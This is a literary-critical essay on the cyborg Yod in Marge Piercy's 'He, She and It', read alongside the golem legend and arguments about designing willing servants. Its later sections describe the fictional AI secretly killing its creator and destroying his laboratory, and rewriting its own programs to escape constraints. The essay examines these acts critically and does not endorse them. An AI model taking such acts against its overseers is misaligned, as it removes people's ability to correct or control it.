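# Yod in Marge Piercy's "He, She and It": a conscious being built as a weapon

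## The novel, the town of Tikva and its illegal defender

*He, She and It* is a science fiction novel about Yod, an artificial man whom a scientist secretly and illegally builds to defend a small self-governing town from a corporation. Its author, Marge Piercy, is an American poet and novelist, born in Detroit in 1936, whose books made her a well-known American feminist. She had written about the future before, most famously in *Woman on the Edge of Time* (1976), in which a woman in a mental hospital contacts a feminist utopia.

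Knopf published the novel in New York in October 1991, and Michael Joseph published it in London the next year as *Body of Glass*. It won the 1993 Arthur C. Clarke Award, the leading British prize for science fiction, under its British title. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Piercy, Marge* also lists it as a winner of the James Tiptree Jr Award, but the Science Fiction Awards Database's page *Marge Piercy* lists it only as shortlisted.

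### The world of 2059

The story opens in January 2059. In 2017 a terrorist's nuclear device burned Jerusalem and set off the Two Week War, which left the Middle East a radioactive desert. Famine, disease and a wrecked climate have since cut the population elsewhere. Twenty-three corporations, called "multis", have divided the world among themselves and replaced most governments. They enforce what Piercy calls "the corporate peace: raids, assassinations, skirmishes, but no wars". If a multi attacks a town, the town has no national army to call on.

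Yakamura-Stichen (Y-S), the multi that matters most to the plot, houses 300,000 people under a dome in the Nebraska desert, and the same number of labourers commute in and out every day. In *Cyborg werden*, a German study of cyborgs in feminist theory and fiction, Fink (2021) shows how closely such a company controls its staff. Their rank determines where they live and whom they may sleep with, and those who can afford it have surgeons remake their faces to the corporate ideal. Nine-tenths of the people of Norika, the former United States and Canada, live outside the domes in the Glop. Piercy uses this name for the poisoned, gang-ruled slum that stretches from the former Boston to the former Atlanta, and for others like it.

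A few free towns belong to neither world. According to Fink, they survive because most lie on the coast, which the multis avoid because it is exposed, and because each sells software or other technology that several multis want. Jews founded one of these towns, Tikva (Hebrew for "hope"), as a refuge from the attacks on them that followed the Two Week War. It lives largely by exporting "chimeras", decoy programs that protect a computer network from intruders. It governs itself by town meeting, where every citizen has a vote and may speak for three minutes on any point, and discussion continues until nearly everyone agrees. One character describes the town's foundation as "libertarian socialism with a strong admixture of anarcho-feminism", along with a good deal of Judaism and environmentalism.

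Machines do much of the work in this world. Houses talk, robots clean, and the rich ride mechanical horses. The law forbids only robots in human form, and has done so since the "cyber-riots" of some years before. *I Am Also a Person* (Botelho, 2017), a study of androids in fiction and film, traces the riots to a fear that human-looking intelligent machines would take the jobs of much of the working population. The ban was therefore meant to protect jobs, not to address what such a machine might do to people or what its makers might owe it. The law also allows the multis to alter humans. Their security guards, known as "apes", are people with inhuman strength and speed from surgery, drugs and implants.

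The ban in Piercy's second chapter covers all machines in human form, so Yod would be illegal even if he were not intelligent. Summaries of the novel sometimes describe a narrower ban. In an essay for the magazine Reactor, Molly Templeton describes human-shaped machines of lesser intelligence as a normal part of life, with only those that can pass for people being illegal.

### Yod and the people around him

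Yod's maker is Avram Stein, a scientist in Tikva whom a former colleague calls both stubborn and a genius. By Fink's account, he spent twenty years trying to build an artificial person and failed every time. Some of his creations were so violent that he destroyed them, and others fell into such despair that they destroyed themselves. He named them after the letters of the Hebrew alphabet. Chet, the eighth, killed Avram's assistant David during a simple role-play meant to teach Chet how to deal with people. Chet had not reached his goal in the exercise at once, and David seemed to be in the way. Yod, named after the tenth letter, is the tenth attempt. Templeton points out that most readers would call him an android, since he is entirely manufactured. Piercy calls him a "cyborg", a word that elsewhere usually means a human with machine parts.

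Avram has a practical reason to break the law. Y-S wants to absorb Tikva, and according to Publishers Weekly's review, *He, She and It*, "information pirates" are killing the town's programmers for the information in its computers. In Piercy's future people plug their minds directly into the network, so an attacker there can kill them. The town needs a guard who can fight inside the network as well as on the street. The guard must also pass for human because the ban makes him illegal, and Avram admits he often had to "sacrifice efficiency to a convincing façade".

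Botelho takes the need for defence at face value and reads Yod's creation as self-protection rather than overreaching ambition. That is a little hard to accept, because Avram had been trying for twenty years and one of his attempts killed an assistant. Avram may well have wanted to build a person whether or not Y-S threatened anybody. He also worked in secret, which kept the townspeople from debating the project as they debate everything else.

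After the failures, Avram turned to Malkah Shipman, the town's most gifted designer of chimeras, who wrote the part of Yod's programming that lets him live among people. Malkah is an old woman with failing eyesight, many former lovers and a serious interest in kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition. Most of the novel follows her granddaughter Shira, whom she brought up. Shira is an expert on how people and large artificial intelligences work together. When the book begins, she works at Y-S, whose court has just given custody of her small son, Ari, to her former husband, Josh, because he holds a higher technical rank. Josh then takes the boy to a space platform for two years. With nothing to keep her in Nebraska, Shira accepts Avram's job offer and goes home to Tikva.

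Shira's job is to teach Yod to behave like a human being. At first she thinks of him as "it". Fink notes that the pronoun changes to "he" as she grows fond of him, and the two later become lovers. When Y-S attacks Malkah inside the network, Yod beats the attack off, as Avram built him to do.

Y-S then offers Shira a new custody hearing, and the meeting turns into a gunfight. Shira's mother, Riva, whom Shira had taken for a dull office worker, comes to protect her and seems to die there. Riva later turns up alive, working with a resistance group in the Glop. Nili, who arrives with Riva, belongs to a hidden community of Israeli and Palestinian women in the ruins of the Middle East. These women have rebuilt their bodies to survive there, which makes Nili a cyborg in the ordinary sense. Shira, Malkah and Yod next break into the Y-S network and find files showing that the corporation has been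 scheming against Shira and the town. A smaller party goes to Nebraska to bring Ari home, and Yod kills Josh during the raid.

Yod, Shira and Ari briefly live as a family. But Yod has asked the town to recognise him as a person, and Y-S wants him for the technology in his body. In a 1992 review, now published by The Shalom Center as *Marge Piercy*, the Jewish writer and activist Arthur Waskow asked whether a cyborg can be a citizen and vote in the town meeting, and whether he can count towards a minyan, the quorum of ten that Jewish public prayer requires. Yod dies attacking Y-S on Avram's orders, and at the same moment blows up the laboratory with Avram in it so that nobody can build another like him.

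### Joseph, the golem of Prague

About one chapter in three is set outside the novel's future world and tells a long bedtime story that Malkah records for Yod. She leaves it for him in the town's network because Avram has forbidden her to see him. The story is about a golem, a being in Jewish legend whom someone shapes from clay and brings to life with sacred words. In it she calls Yod "my own little Golem".

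Her story takes place in the Jewish ghetto of Prague around 1600. Rabbi Judah Loew, a real scholar known to Jews as the Maharal, expects Christian mobs to attack at Easter and thinks of making a golem to guard the ghetto. His granddaughter Chava, a midwife who reads seven languages and prepares his writings for the printer, is the obvious person to consult. He decides against it, partly because he suspects she would think he was usurping women's power to give life. He makes the golem, a clay man named Joseph, who begins patrolling the ghetto.

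Joseph is enormous and very strong. In the older versions that Fink compares with Piercy's, the golem is a servant who can neither speak nor feel. Joseph talks, falls in love, learns to read with Chava's help, and asks difficult questions. Templeton quotes several, including "Why do people make promises and then break them?" and "What does it mean to mourn?" Joseph defends the ghetto successfully. By then he thinks of himself as a man and asks to go on living, but Loew turns him back into clay once the danger has passed.

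Piercy arranges the chapters so that each stage of Joseph's life appears alongside a stage of Yod's. Templeton calls Joseph's tale a lesson and a warning about living at the mercy of one's creator, but sees one large difference between the two defenders, which is that Joseph, unlike Yod, cannot change himself. While the town still needs him, Yod also hears what happened to Joseph once he was no longer needed.

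The golem who protects Prague's Jews is fairly new, though Malkah tells all this as an old family story. *Brave New Golems*, in the Jewish Review of Books, traces the golem's history. The word occurs once in the Bible, for an unformed human body. The Talmud, the collection of rabbinic law and lore, has a brief story about a rabbi who makes a man and a colleague who returns him to dust. Medieval mystics made golems as an exercise in contemplation and dissolved them at once. No story connected Loew with a golem until after his death, and the early versions were about a household servant who goes wrong. The protector appears only towards the end of the nineteenth century. In I. L. Peretz's satirical version of 1893, he defends the ghetto so thoroughly that the Jews beg their rabbi to stop him, because they fear no Gentiles will be left to heat their ovens on the Sabbath.

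The most popular Jewish telling came in 1909 from Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi who said he had found a seventeenth-century manuscript. There was no manuscript, and Rosenberg had made up most of the stories himself. In them, Loew and a golem called Yossele defeat the plots of an antisemitic priest named Thaddeus. Piercy's golem is called Joseph, for which Yossele is the Yiddish pet form, and her Loew faces the same priest. The tradition that Malkah hands down to Yod therefore dates, in its main outline, from the early twentieth century.

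### What Piercy drew on

Piercy first heard of the golem from her grandmother Hannah. She told the Jewish Women's Archive in *An Interview with Marge Piercy* (2017) that she had always wanted to write a golem story but saw how to do it only when she connected the golem with artificial intelligence. She then read "just about everybody's Golem stories" and what she could find by and about the historical Loew, and visited Prague twice.

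Piercy consulted the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the parts of the book about machines. The staff there became fans of the finished novel and compiled a glossary of its Yiddish words. In her acknowledgments, Piercy also thanks the artificial intelligence group of the Boston Computer Society, whose meetings and newsletters she followed, and says that companies were already trying to let people "walk into" data.

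In the same pages, Piercy credits Donna Haraway's essay "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985) as "extremely suggestive". Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, argued that the lines between human, animal and machine were breaking down, and that feminists could make use of this instead of defending nature against technology. Fink records that Haraway in turn named *Woman on the Edge of Time* as an influence on the manifesto. Piercy took the plugs, data pirates and corporate fortresses from William Gibson and other writers of cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction she had not heard of until a student in Chicago told her that she had anticipated it. Tikva had a forerunner in a novel by Waskow, who showed colleagues some fifty pages of it around 1965. In it, a nuclear attack destroys Jerusalem and Jews set up a commonwealth in New England. Waskow gave the book up and forgot about it, but decades later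 Piercy told him that she had kept the idea.

Others had linked the golem with the computer before Piercy. In *Golem: Modern Wars and Their Monsters* (2016), the literary scholar Maya Barzilai argues that modern wars keep bringing the golem back, each time in a new form. *The Mutable Monster*, Cohen's 2017 review of the book, follows her examples. The German director Paul Wegener returned from the trenches and in 1920 filmed a golem with a human side. A year later H. Leivick wrote a Yiddish play in which a golem created as a saviour sheds Jewish blood. In the 1940s the Hebrew press called the Arab enemy a golem, while the novelist S. Y. Agnon portrayed a soldier with a brain injury as one. Barzilai's last group is Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, and Piercy. In their work the clay man becomes a thinking machine, and Barzilai writes of "ethical golems",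 whose conduct exposes their makers' moral failings. On this reading, the makers in Piercy's novel finally choose to stop making cyborg servants.

The essay in the Jewish Review of Books accepts only part of this. It finds the comparison between Wegener's clay and the mud of the trenches strained, and doubts that dread of war can explain why golems now appear in fantasy novels and Pokémon GO. But it calls Barzilai's pages on Piercy illuminating. Barzilai's case is easier to make there, because Joseph and Yod are both fighters from the day they wake.

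## How Yod's values came to conflict with his function

Avram built Yod to defend Tikva by force, and Yod defends it until he dies. But he comes to want a family, a place in the town's religious life and an end to killing. These wishes grow out of abilities that Malkah gave him. He can express them but can do little about them, because Avram ultimately decides what he is free to do.

### What each programmer put in

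Critics disagree about why several of Avram's earlier models were "uncontrollably violent", a phrase Silber (2024) quotes from the novel in *Compassion, Ethics, and AI in Literary Works*. In Reactor, Templeton blames the shock of waking, when a new cyborg received its knowledge, its desires and a strong drive to defend all at once. Botelho thinks the models turned violent when they could not make sense of a situation. Chet's killing of David fits Botelho's explanation better, because Chet mistook the man for an obstacle.

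Malkah's additions dealt with both problems. She built in a delay so that awareness came to Yod in stages, though he still remembers a searing pain and says, "I cried out in terror". She also made him curious. The novel describes this as a habit, "Explore, taste, try, then evaluate", which gives him some reason to find out what a person is doing before treating them as an obstacle. Finally, she gave him a need for other people and the power to change himself.

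Avram gave Yod his strength, his logic and his drive to protect. Critics often describe Avram's ideal as "pure reason, pure logic and pure violence", but the phrase comes from Malkah, who had fallen out with him, and it may be unfair. According to Botelho, Avram himself calls Yod "not a human person but a person", which suggests that he saw Yod as more than a weapon.

Yod gets his force from a man and his feeling from a woman, which looks like an old stereotype. Templeton answers that Piercy is describing how society trains men and women, not what they are by nature. Yod receives both kinds of training at once, without a childhood in which to sort them out.

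Malkah also gave him one absolute rule, a block on sexual violence. She could hardly add a similar block on killing, because killing was part of his job, so she had to rely on his character and hope that his interest in people would outweigh the rest of it.

### Whether the conflict was unavoidable

Botelho argues that the conflict was inherent in Yod's job. Because of the ban, he must pass for a man to defend Tikva, and this requires programming that lets him learn and think. Over time, that programming gives him a sense of self and sympathy with others, which work against his purpose as a defender, a contradiction Botelho calls unsolvable.

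Yod needed a disguise only because of the law, but Avram had a second reason to want a cyborg who understood people. A defender who works among the people he protects has to be able to tell them from their enemies, whether or not he looks human. Chet killed David during a private lesson, when he had no need to pass as human.

The claim that understanding people leads to caring about them is harder to accept, since confidence tricksters understand people very well. Botelho's own article discusses a counterexample, the android Ava in the film *Ex Machina* (2015). Ava understands a young programmer well enough to win his sympathy and use him to escape, but she feels nothing for him and leaves him to die. Yod turned out differently because Malkah gave him a need for closeness as well as social skill. Without that need, he might have been a more obedient weapon, though Ava's example suggests he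 would also have been dangerous to the people around him.

Malkah's choices contributed a good deal to the conflict. Sympathy can also lead to violence, because people will fight for those they love.

### How Yod comes to see himself as a weapon

Yod knows from early on that Avram destroys cyborgs who disappoint him. He calls Avram "Father" partly because he hopes the bond will protect him. At this stage he fears Avram but has not yet objected to what Avram wants him to do.

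Yod first feels real distress about his own nature when he reads Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. Gadi, Avram's son and Shira's first love, remarks in front of him that Frankenstein "built a monster", as Avram has. Shira tells Yod to forget it, but he reads the novel anyway and decides that Gadi was right and that he is "just such a monster. Something unnatural." Silber points out that Frankenstein's creature also learns about himself from books, which sometimes delight him but more often leave him dejected.

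Shira answers that everyone is unnatural now. She has implants in her eyes and a computer socket in her skull, Malkah's eyes have been rebuilt twice, and Avram has an artificial heart. Yod, she says, is only "a purer form of what we're all tending to". He is not convinced, and later tells her, "you belong to the earth and I don't". Shira's argument is a good one about what he is made of, but it leaves out that he was built to kill people, which was not the purpose of Avram's artificial heart.

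Yod raises this conflict himself after a synagogue service, which he attends posing as Avram's nephew. He likes taking part in something that people have done for thousands of years, and feels "a sense of belonging". The prayers to a Creator trouble him because they remind him of Avram, "whom I cannot worship". The congregation's prayers for peace upset him most, because he is, in his words, "a weapon". He suspects that his programming conflicts with the ethics he has just heard praised.

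"Only for defense," Shira replies, and even she feels that this is inadequate. That answer would comfort a soldier who had chosen to defend his home and could refuse an order to do anything else, but Yod has made no such choice. Someone also has to decide what counts as an attack, and in Yod's case that person is usually Avram.

After killing to save Shira's life, Yod tells her that he enjoyed it. He senses that this is wrong and supposes that he was programmed to find killing as intense as sex or mastering a new skill. Malkah tells him that he cannot help the urge, but that the counterweight she gave him may in time help him learn to use his strength more wisely. If Yod has understood himself correctly, violence is one of his own desires as well as a purpose others imposed on him, and he has come to disapprove of it.

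### The killing of Josh

The raid to recover Ari makes Shira's answer harder to defend, because Yod kills a man who has not attacked Tikva and who has legal custody of the boy.

The raid was arguably defensive. Y-S had already used Ari as bait, giving Shira five minutes to choose between her son and the safety of Malkah, Yod and the town. As long as the corporation held him, it could try again. This justifies taking Ari but does not by itself justify killing Josh. The SuperSummary study guide mentions that the raiders drugged a woman whom Ari later asks about as his grandmother. They therefore had a way to subdue someone without killing, although it is hard to judge whether it would have worked on Josh.

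Yod's attachment to Shira seems to have given his violence a new target here. The purpose Avram built him for gave him no reason to go near Josh, but Shira's happiness did, because Josh stood between her and her son. Yod's killing of a man who was in the way is uncomfortably reminiscent of Chet, though Yod understood people far better than Chet did.

Malkah's additions did restrain Yod to some extent. Chet killed the assistant who was teaching him, whereas Yod spends months learning from Shira and becomes devoted to her. His attachments make him safe for the people close to him, but they do much less to protect a stranger whom those people regard as an enemy.

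The same is true of many human beings, including Shira, who comes to see that her love for Ari works on her much as programming works on Yod, and that she would sacrifice anyone for the boy. She blames herself for Josh's death: "Yod killed, but I let him". Silber cites the critic Diane Sautter, who thinks that Shira at first treats Yod as an instrument for her own recovery. In the raid she arguably uses him as an instrument again, for her own purpose rather than Avram's.

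Yod's life with the family he wanted begins with the death of Ari's father. Yod has studied hundreds of books on childcare, and when he plays with Ari back in Tikva, the boy asks about his father.

### The plea to the town

By the time Yod appeals to the town, he has killed for Shira as well as for Tikva. He asks the townspeople to recognise him as a person and to release him from the duty to kill. "I think and feel and have existence just like you", he tells them. Waltonen, in *Loving the Other in Science Fiction by Women*, describes him as wanting the freedom to choose not to be a weapon.

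Yod asked for recognition and for release from killing, and the town could have granted one without the other. Everyone in Tikva takes a turn at defence, and after the raid the townspeople arm themselves and train under Nili. Recognition would not have excused Yod from fighting alongside them, but it would have given him a say in when the town fought and the standing to refuse. Release from killing altogether was a larger request, because Y-S was still a threat and nobody else could do what he did.

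Avram opposes even small steps towards independence for Yod. He argues against letting Yod live outside the laboratory and thinks of him as replaceable, saying he can make another "starting tomorrow". This is hard to reconcile with his remark that Yod is a person. A copy might do the same work, but it would not have lived Yod's life, and Avram does not consider that in his plans.

Malkah defends Yod most directly when she argues with outsiders who want to buy him. "Persons cannot be sold", she tells them, and anyone who wants Yod must hire him with his consent. One of the would-be buyers, Dr Vogt, replies that machines have no will of their own, only programming that sets their goals and compels them to pursue those goals. He compares people who see a will in this to his small son, who used to say that a chair had hit him. Another, Dr Yatsuko, grants that Yod has a mind but denies that he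 is conscious. Yod answers that he has "as much consciousness as you do".

The comparison with the chair is weak, because Yod has goals, thinks about them and has come to reject some of them. The buyers also have an interest in calling him a thing, because they can buy him only if he is one. Yod's own word can't settle whether he is a person either, since Malkah programmed him to live among people, and a cyborg without any inner life might have learned to say the same. Readers also see him mostly from the point of view of Shira, who is in love with him.

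The town may be deciding about something other than consciousness. Waltonen observes that Malkah's house, which talks and has a personality, is also sentient, and that it keeps reminding Shira that Yod is not human and should not behave as if he were. Botelho more cautiously calls such house computers semi-conscious. If Waltonen is right, the people of Tikva have lived with conscious machines for years without asking whether any of them should have a vote. Unlike the house, Yod has a human body, close relationships and a request of his own.

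The town did not recognise Yod's personhood, as Botelho writes, though this does not mean the town voted against him. In a passage that Silber quotes, Shira expects the debate to resume every night until the town reaches its usual agreement, but this does not happen in time to help Yod. The procedure protects every citizen from a hasty majority, but it leaves Yod under Avram's control while the debate continues.

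### What Joseph and Yod could not change

In *The Cyborg and the Golem*, Kluchin sees both Yod and Joseph, the golem of Malkah's story, as moral and emotional men whom others expect to function as weapons. Although Joseph can want another life, he cannot change himself to suit it. He wants to comfort people, but "What he touches usually breaks". When the mob attacks the ghetto, he crushes its leader's skull, kills a group of musketeers and takes a bullet himself, then starts repairing the gates.

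Yod becomes less literal and better at reading people as Shira teaches him. Templeton adds that Yod can rewrite his own programs to get around things he has learned to fear. Yod tells Shira that he corrects himself and that his programming is no more absolute than hers.

Shira discovers from Avram's laboratory logs that he built a self-destruct code into every cyborg he made. In Botelho's reading, Yod's programming gives him emotional intelligence but blocks his agency, and when Avram orders him to destroy himself, Yod cannot override the order.

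## The argument that a weapon should not be conscious

Yod dies before the people of Tikva have decided whether he is a person. In the recorded message he leaves for Shira, he no longer asks for anything for himself but argues that nobody should again make a conscious weapon, a being that is made for violence but can suffer, regret and feel guilt.

### The order and the last message

After the raid in which Josh died, Y-S accuses Yod of murder and demands that Tikva hand him over. When the town's delegation refuses, Y-S threatens to send wave after wave of assassins and gives the town three days to reconsider. The first assassins arrive before the deadline. Yod stops them and, according to the SuperSummary guide, enjoys the harder duels.

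Riva then reports that Y-S wants to take Yod to a gathering of its most important people. Avram orders him to go and set off the self-destruct mechanism in his body to kill "as many of their top people as possible" (quoted in Silber). Malkah argues with Avram, and Shira cannot accept the plan, but Avram is sure he can build another Yod. Yod says goodbye to the two women and makes them promise to stay at home until he is dead.

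They are still there when an explosion in Avram's laboratory rattles the windows. The fire burns for an hour before anyone can control it, and it destroys Avram's life's work. Avram is dead. Yod has obeyed Avram's order and made sure that Avram died with him. His attack cripples Y-S, which loses interest in Tikva.

Yod tells Shira in the message, "I was a mistake." He says he has done "one good thing with my death" by making sure there will be no others like him. He cannot understand why anyone would want to be a soldier, "but at least people sometimes have a choice to obey or refuse", whereas he had none. He asks her to forget him and bring up Ari.

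Botelho quotes the central sentence of Yod's message as "A weapon should not have conscience", but "conscience" may be the wrong word. Elsewhere in the article she writes "conscience" where she clearly means consciousness, for example when she describes androids who copy their minds into new bodies. The choice of word changes the argument, because a being can be conscious without having a conscience. A dog can suffer pain, for example, but it probably has no conscience and so can't feel guilt. Yod goes on to say that a weapon should not be able to suffer for what it does, to regret or to feel guilt. All of these require consciousness, so he more likely means that a weapon should not be conscious.

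His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A conscious weapon can suffer because of what it does, and can feel guilty about it.
2. Its makers do not allow it to refuse.
3. Anyone who makes a being under those conditions wrongs it.
4. So nobody should make one.

Yod says outright that he could not refuse. He never quite says that Avram wronged him by making him, and by "a mistake" he might mean only that he did more harm than good. But without the claim that his creation wronged him, the message would only be a complaint about how Avram treated him, and better treatment would resolve it.

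### What Malkah and Shira conclude

Malkah had her own doubts about making people. *Augmented Intimacies* (Christmas, 2014), a study of love stories in science fiction, quotes an early passage in which she says that anyone who makes a person usurps God's power, and calls this "dangerous to the soul, dangerous to the world". Her objection would rule out making any artificial person, even one who was free from the start.

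By the time Malkah is waiting in the courtyard with Shira and Nili, before the explosion, she objects to the purpose for which Yod was made. She now thinks "the creation of a conscious being as any kind of tool" was wrong. Her conclusion is broader than Yod's, because it covers an artificial nanny or lover as well as a weapon. She has some reason to think of lovers, since she had slept with Yod before Shira came home, as Shira works out from gaps in Malkah's notes.

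Shira faces the question later, when she finds Avram's old logs while spring cleaning. They contain enough to rebuild Yod, who had wrongly thought he had made this impossible. She imagines a cyborg who would "look just like Yod" but be a lover instead of a weapon, and who "belonged only to her". On her way to start building him, she finds herself where the laboratory had stood and remembers Yod's message. She decides that she "could not manufacture a being to serve her, even in love", and destroys the logs.

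The SuperSummary guide adds that Shira also decided against it because the new cyborg would not have been Yod, and because Yod had asked that there be no more. His request might have been reason enough, whether or not his argument was sound. But the reason Shira gives herself is closer to Malkah's. The new cyborg would not have had to kill anyone, and Shira would have been kind to him, but he would have had no more say in loving her than Yod had in fighting for Avram.

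### Whether a conscious weapon has to suffer

Yod regrets killing Josh, and the prayers for peace distress him, yet he enjoys fighting almost to the end. A designer who heard his message might keep the enjoyment and leave out the guilt. That would satisfy the demand that a weapon should not feel guilty, but it is not what Yod wanted.

A weapon that felt no guilt would be much more dangerous, because guilt gives a fighter a reason to check who is in front of him and to stop when he can. Chet, who killed his teacher for being in the way, may show what a cyborg without guilt is like. Yod's suffering was therefore not just a fault that a better programmer could have removed.

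Making a weapon with no experiences would avoid harming the weapon itself. Such a weapon might still be worse for everybody else, partly because of the responsibility gap, the worry that nobody can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does. Yod's argument is about what makers owe to the beings they make, and it gives no reason to think that unconscious weapons are acceptable.

### A defender who is glad to serve

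Perhaps Avram just gave Yod the wrong desires, and a defender who loved the work would have had no complaint. In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), Petersen defends the idea of willing artificial servants who are persons in every morally relevant sense. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can make people from any material and with any inborn desires, and asks which people we may use it to make.

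Petersen begins with an ordinary baby, which seems no worse than one conceived by IVF. He then considers a person born with a passion for sculpture or mathematics. Evolution might one day produce people like that, and nobody would call them unfree, so he sees no reason to call an exact copy made by a designer unfree. He says the same of a person who likes nothing better than helping others. His last case is a person who loves doing laundry. That person did not choose the desire, but human beings did not choose their appetite for food either. If a strong inborn desire to sculpt leaves someone free, he argues, an equally strong desire to wash clothes does too.

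Petersen defends designing servants, though he admits that he sometimes feels there is "something ethically fishy" about it. He thinks it would be wrong to design a person with a strong desire to kill or inflict pain, or one who craves tasks that are dangerous to them. It would also be wrong to make a servant continue after they came to reject the work. Yod believes Avram programmed him to enjoy killing. The work destroys him, and he had asked the town to release him from it. Even Petersen would therefore have to condemn the way Avram treated Yod.

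A more careful maker might build a guard who loved keeping people safe and hated killing. That guard would be content most of the time, but would suffer as Yod did whenever killing was the only way to stop an attacker. The maker could prevent this only by making the guard enjoy killing, which Petersen rules out, or feel indifferent to it, which would be reckless. Laundry is an easier case because nothing about it should upset a decent person.

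Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, objects even to the happy launderer. He considers the hardest case for his objection, in which the servants are joyful, never have to do anything immoral and could leave at any time. He still thinks that their makers would impair their autonomy, their ability to govern themselves. All of a mere servant's wishes come from another person's wishes. It vacuums, for example, because somebody else wants a clean room.

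Bales compares the servant to a wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She seems to lack something important even if she is content, and the servant would have less of a life of its own than she has.

Part of this argument comes from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. As Bales reports, they argued in 2020 that a servant willing to give up its existence for trivial human wishes would lack self-respect, because it would not recognise that it matters as much as the people it serves. Yod's death does not fit that description well, because he dies to save people he loves, and it is Avram who places little value on Yod's life.

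Schwitzgebel and Garza also want designers to leave artificial minds open to new values. Bales finds support for this in the work of the philosopher Mele, who holds that a maker compels a being by implanting a desire that it cannot in practice get rid of. Humans have a few desires like that, such as the desire for food, but they can change many others.

Petersen's counterexample is the Labrador, which people bred to enjoy fetching but whose enjoyment is plainly its own. Bales answers that a Labrador also wants many other things, and often wants to fetch long after its owner has had enough. This is a good reply, but it also shows how narrow his objection is. It would be much harder to object to a launderer who also had friends and a taste for Shakespeare, which Petersen allows for. Bales also assumes that a person's autonomy depends on their history and relationships. A reader who judges autonomy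 only by the person's present state of mind may still side with Petersen.

Malkah's additions gave Yod wishes of his own, so he is not a mere servant in Bales's sense. They made him more of a person but also made the work harder for him to bear. Without them he might have suffered less, but he would have been more thoroughly Avram's creature. As long as Yod had to fight on command, Malkah could lessen either harm only by making the other worse.

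*Avoiding the Bog of Moral Hazard for AI*, a forum post about real AI development, recommends that people avoid such cases altogether and make either beings they will treat as equals or tools that cannot suffer. For now, it recommends making only the tools.

### Whether Avram wronged Yod by making him

If Avram had not wanted a weapon, he would not have made Yod at all. Yod's life also had much good in it, and in the message he calls the people he is leaving "my friends, my life, my joy", so it is hard to say that Avram made him worse off. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem, in which an act can seem wrong even though the only person it could have wronged would not exist without it. Petersen uses it to defend the happy launderer, who could not have been a sculptor instead, because the sculptor would have been somebody else.

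Bales replies that people can do wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may do her no harm on balance, but he still wrongs her because the choice was hers. Bales takes a more serious example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple has a child in order to sell it into slavery. The couple would have done something terrible even though the child might prefer that life to none. Bales draws on Smolkin's suggestion that people wrong a child when they bring it into a life without some of the main things a good life needs, one of which is autonomy.

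The slave child's case is close to Yod's. Like the couple, Avram created someone for a purpose that left that person no say in his own life. Yod can be glad to have known Shira and still have a just complaint against Avram, so the nonidentity problem does not defeat Yod's argument.

### Would freedom to refuse have been enough?

Yod may have had more freedom than he says. He agreed to the attack partly because he expected Y-S to go on until it had killed one or all of the people he loved, a reason a free man might have had. The SuperSummary guide also points out that he killed Avram despite being programmed not to harm him. If he could overcome that programming, perhaps he could have overcome the order to die.

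But Yod had little to gain by refusing. Avram had built a bomb into him, the town had given him no rights, and the assassins would have kept coming. Many human conscripts have had no better choice, which is presumably why Yod says only that people "sometimes" have a choice. A conscript, though, usually had another life before the war and can hope to go back to it.

If Tikva had made Yod a citizen, removed the bomb and let him turn down any mission, he would probably still have defended the town for Shira's sake, much as its other citizens do. Those changes would have met the complaint in his message, but Avram would still have given him a drive to defend and, if Yod is right, a taste for killing. Parents who have a son to run the family farm do him little harm if they let him become a dentist instead, but they have not built a desire to farm into him.

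A right to refuse removes most of the wrong by giving up most of what Avram wanted. It would be hard to call a Yod with this right a weapon, since nobody could rely on him to attack when told to, and Avram would hardly have spent twenty years on him.

### Whether the danger excused the town

Bales thinks that the reasons against making willing servants are strong, but that other reasons can outweigh them. The survival of a town is plausibly one of them. Yod saved Malkah's life and ended the threat from Y-S, and it is not clear that anybody else could have done either.

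The excuse applies better to the townspeople than to Avram, who built Yod without asking them. Yod's presence also created some of the danger. Silber opens her chapter on the novel with the line "What you created to improve security seems to have attracted more danger". When Yod beat off the attack on Malkah, Y-S learned what he could do and later threatened Tikva to get him.

In Malkah's story of the golem, Rabbi Loew has a better excuse than Avram. Even with Joseph fighting, the mob's attack on the ghetto leaves 53 Jews dead. But that excuse lasts only as long as the danger, and afterwards Loew owed Joseph his freedom, or at least his life. Instead he sends Joseph to the attic on the pretext of a job, turns him back into clay while Joseph pleads, and locks the door, keeping the body in case later generations need it. Avram sacrifices Yod while the town is still in danger. A town in desperate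 need might be forgiven for making a conscious defender, but it would then have to treat him as a citizen who had served in an emergency, and neither Yod nor Joseph is ever treated that way.

### The killing of Avram

Critics tend to pass quickly over Avram's death. Botelho praises Yod's last decision as autonomous and mentions the destruction of the technology, but does not mention Avram's death. Kluchin says only that Yod took his creator with him so that nobody could make more of his kind.

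Yod had a serious reason for killing Avram. Avram was planning a replacement before Yod had left, and he carried much of the necessary knowledge in his head, so burning his records might only have delayed him. Yod thought the next cyborg would be another victim. But Avram was not attacking anyone at that moment, and Yod acted alone and in secret, as Avram had when he built him. Yod did not give Avram a chance to change his mind, and he did not ask the town to stop him. The town meeting was slow, but it was already discussing Yod, and the project was illegal.

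Yod's argument that a weapon should not be conscious can be right even though he killed Avram, just as a man can be right that slavery is wrong and still do wrong in escaping it. But the killing makes it harder to accept Yod's picture of himself as a weapon without a choice, since nobody ordered it. It also gives people who don't care about cyborgs' feelings a reason to agree with him, because a weapon that can feel resentment may turn on its maker.

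### Nili as the alternative

Malkah still favors mixing people with machines. She calls Nili "the right path" and thinks it better to put machine parts into people than to make "machines that feel and yet are still controlled like robots". Nili has sensors and extremely fast reflexes, and fights about as well as anyone in the book except Yod. Kluchin notes that Haraway, whose essay on cyborgs had influenced Piercy, later chose Nili instead of Yod as her model of a cyborg.

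Nili has the freedom that Yod lacks. When Gadi secretly records her and offers her to his employers as a future star, she crushes a brick in her hand and asks Malkah to get word to them that organ harvesters have killed her. She has a home to return to and a six-year-old daughter she misses. Nobody in Tikva holds a meeting about whether she is a person. When Shira wonders whether Nili is human or machine, Riva asks, "Where do you draw the line?"

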